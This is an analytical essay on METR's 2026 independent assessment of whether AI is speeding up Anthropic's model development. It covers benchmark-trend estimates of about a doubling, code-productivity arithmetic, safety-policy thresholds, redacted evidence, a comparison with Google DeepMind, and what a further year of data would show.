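In the autumn of 2026 METR saw many of the figures that economists had wanted AI companies to publish. Anthropic let a METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the team did not ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

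METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3.

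### A steeper line

The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public scores. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as public models.

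*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend in Anthropic's scores on METR's chart at 29 points a year. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
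| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's version, with a jump when Mythos arrived | 1.63 times, plus the jump |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Because the index has no natural unit, METR has to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. If the scale stretched gains at the top by half, a true speed-up of about 1.3 would look like 1.9. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so goodness of fit does little to narrow the range.

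METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could still be about right.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a big advance on its predecessors, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned at the time that it might be an outlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But the scores of unreleased models kept climbing steeply afterwards, which is evidence against this reading. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate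 of about 1.7, and including the unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump but finds that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fits the chart quite well. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

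### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 (if the causes are multiplied) or 1.8 (if they are added). If the true acceleration is only a factor of 1.4, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.3.

The argument that AI caused the acceleration relies largely on ruling out other causes. Models can improve faster because a company uses more computing power, hires more people, finds a better way of training, or gives its researchers better tools. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, but growth at the old rate should not double the pace of progress.

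METR's finding about computing rules out one explanation that looked plausible in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training computing, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and so was perhaps five times as large. Such an increase would bring forward later gains, because a company cannot keep making increases of that size. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and had caught up, which METR's finding does not rule out.

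Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the speed-up, since one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them with AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

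One such factor may be a better training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's scores on the public index also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much with research. The slope of Anthropic's scores didn't change this way in 2024, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gained the same benefit from reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI.

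This explanation fits both the size of the change and its duration, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR's account is compatible with it for late 2025 but differs on what has kept the pace high since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can only check that claim against other evidence. The most detailed public figures are about computer code.

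### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this increase might mean for the pace of research.

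Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the amount of code increases eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

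The estimated rise in overall output depends little on how far code can substitute for other work. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have spent less time coding. For them to produce eight times as much code in that time, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. They would have spent the saved hours on the other work, and overall output would still have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

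Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI agents do not supply. Kwa uses a rule of thumb that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, multiplying output by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires 3.5 times the output.

Much of the extra code may also be worth little. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote more code for a task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as much. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with important code than with routine code, researchers' output only about doubles and research goes about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers may also ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as the diagram Kwa's colleagues made of every dependency between a project's tasks. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only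 with code, which probably makes the estimate too low.

Kwa also gives the amount of code per person in earlier quarters, so the same two steps can give a rough history of AI's contribution:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researchers' output | Pace of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
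| April to June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures support METR's account of the timing, since AI's help was too small in late 2025 to explain a doubling but could have explained most of one by the following summer. If AI's help grew that much while the other causes stayed in place, Anthropic's scores should have climbed faster and faster during the year, but METR summarises the whole year with a single faster rate. The other causes may have faded, new ideas may have become harder to find, or the scores may be too noisy to show a gradual change.

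Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, reasons in the opposite direction, from the doubled pace to the amount of help it would take. If larger training runs and better software each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training computing grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the software speedup, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so by now it may take about ten times as much labour.

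In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In the trial that Kwa uses, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial was in early 2025, with much weaker models and people less used to them, but it shows how wrong such impressions can be. By Kwa's rule, a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast, about double what METR found. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or extra labour adds less to progress than Kwa's rule implies.

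### Anthropic's August figure

Anthropic had good reason to care whether the factor was just below or just above 2, because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason.

The company's statements moved towards that line during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a lasting doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence available that month "extremely limited" and said AI companies could do much better. In August, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling.

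METR read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording implied a precision that Anthropic did not have.

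METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger study, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in its May review of the previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

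By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's study shows that it already has. That does not quite follow from the benchmark figure, because METR compared the past year's progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. METR also says that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average, the speedup falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.6.

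### Evidence that only METR has seen

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say when a redaction mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

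Anthropic says the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about them. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

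The public can therefore partly examine the measurement of 1.9, but has to take the expert judgement of 80% on trust. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, it kept control of its conclusions, and by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected to find much acceleration. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that its future access to AI companies may depend on their goodwill. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

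### Other measures and another laboratory

Epoch AI found progress clearly speeding up in programming and mathematics, but not on every measure. METR's result is similarly limited to well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

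By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own research had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment in its organisation. This is a counterexample to the idea that a company must be progressing faster if AI writes its code.

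Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement and the October one can both be true, because AI may do a large share of the work and still only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. But the interview is much weaker evidence than the October statement, which came with measurements.

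### Why a doubling fits both readings

For forecasters, METR observed the feedback loop that Good's successors had predicted. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company doing software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If Cotra is right that doubling the overall pace requires two to three times as much progress in software, Anthropic is ahead of that scenario. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

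Critics can reply that the evidence comes from one company, concerns tasks with checkable answers, and is mostly secret. They can add that people still run the process. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Naam interprets internal OpenAI and Google data as showing that AI is improving at real research work much more slowly than benchmark forecasts suggest.

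These objections are stronger against the forecast of superintelligence than against the finding that research at Anthropic has sped up. A critic who denies that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it another way, and Davidson points out that not every alternative is reassuring. If the same research effort now produces more progress than it used to, the loop would be stronger once AI took over the research. Faster growth in staff or in computing for experiments would not imply this.

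Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a doubled pace is not enough to tell whether progress will run away. A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway progress can still speed it up, and one with half the necessary strength would settle at twice the old pace. With a loop above the threshold, progress would also reach twice the old pace, but would then keep accelerating.

As Davidson explains, the doubling counts against the extreme sceptical view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing. If that were true, Anthropic could not have sped up as it apparently did. The doubling does not rule out the more moderate view that research could reach several times today's pace before scarce computing stopped it from accelerating further. Some new methods may also appear only when companies train larger models, so research could slow if training runs stopped growing.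 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

### What a second year would show

The acceleration began in October 2025, so METR had only one year of faster progress to examine. A second year of data would distinguish between some of the explanations. The table uses dprkay's figure of 29 points a year for the current pace.

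| AECI points gained from October 2026 to October 2027 | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| About 15, the old pace | A temporary cause, such as catching up with rivals or one very large model |
| About 29, the present pace | A lasting improvement, with no sign yet that the acceleration compounds |
| About 58, twice the present pace | Compounding, as a runaway would require, unless computing or staff also grew much faster |

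Only a large change in the rate of progress would be clear. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to between 23 and 43 points a year, so a rise from 29 to 36 points a year could easily be measurement error. The benchmarks may also become less useful, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

Cotra argues that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. A year of progress at the present pace could therefore mean either that AI's contribution had stopped growing or that it was growing quickly while the problems got harder just as fast. To tell which, METR would need to publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted this time, along with figures for hiring and for the computing power used in experiments.

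Anthropic might also slow down on purpose. According to White's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the company has begun to take voluntary steps. If Anthropic holds back its own research, a return to 15 points a year would be weak evidence of how fast AI could have improved.

Data from OpenAI would be especially useful because its scores already began rising faster once, in 2024. If reasoning training explains both companies' accelerations, OpenAI has already had the resulting doubling in its rate of improvement and should not get another merely because its agents write more code. A second acceleration at OpenAI, without faster growth in computing or a comparable change in training, would be strong evidence that AI was the cause.
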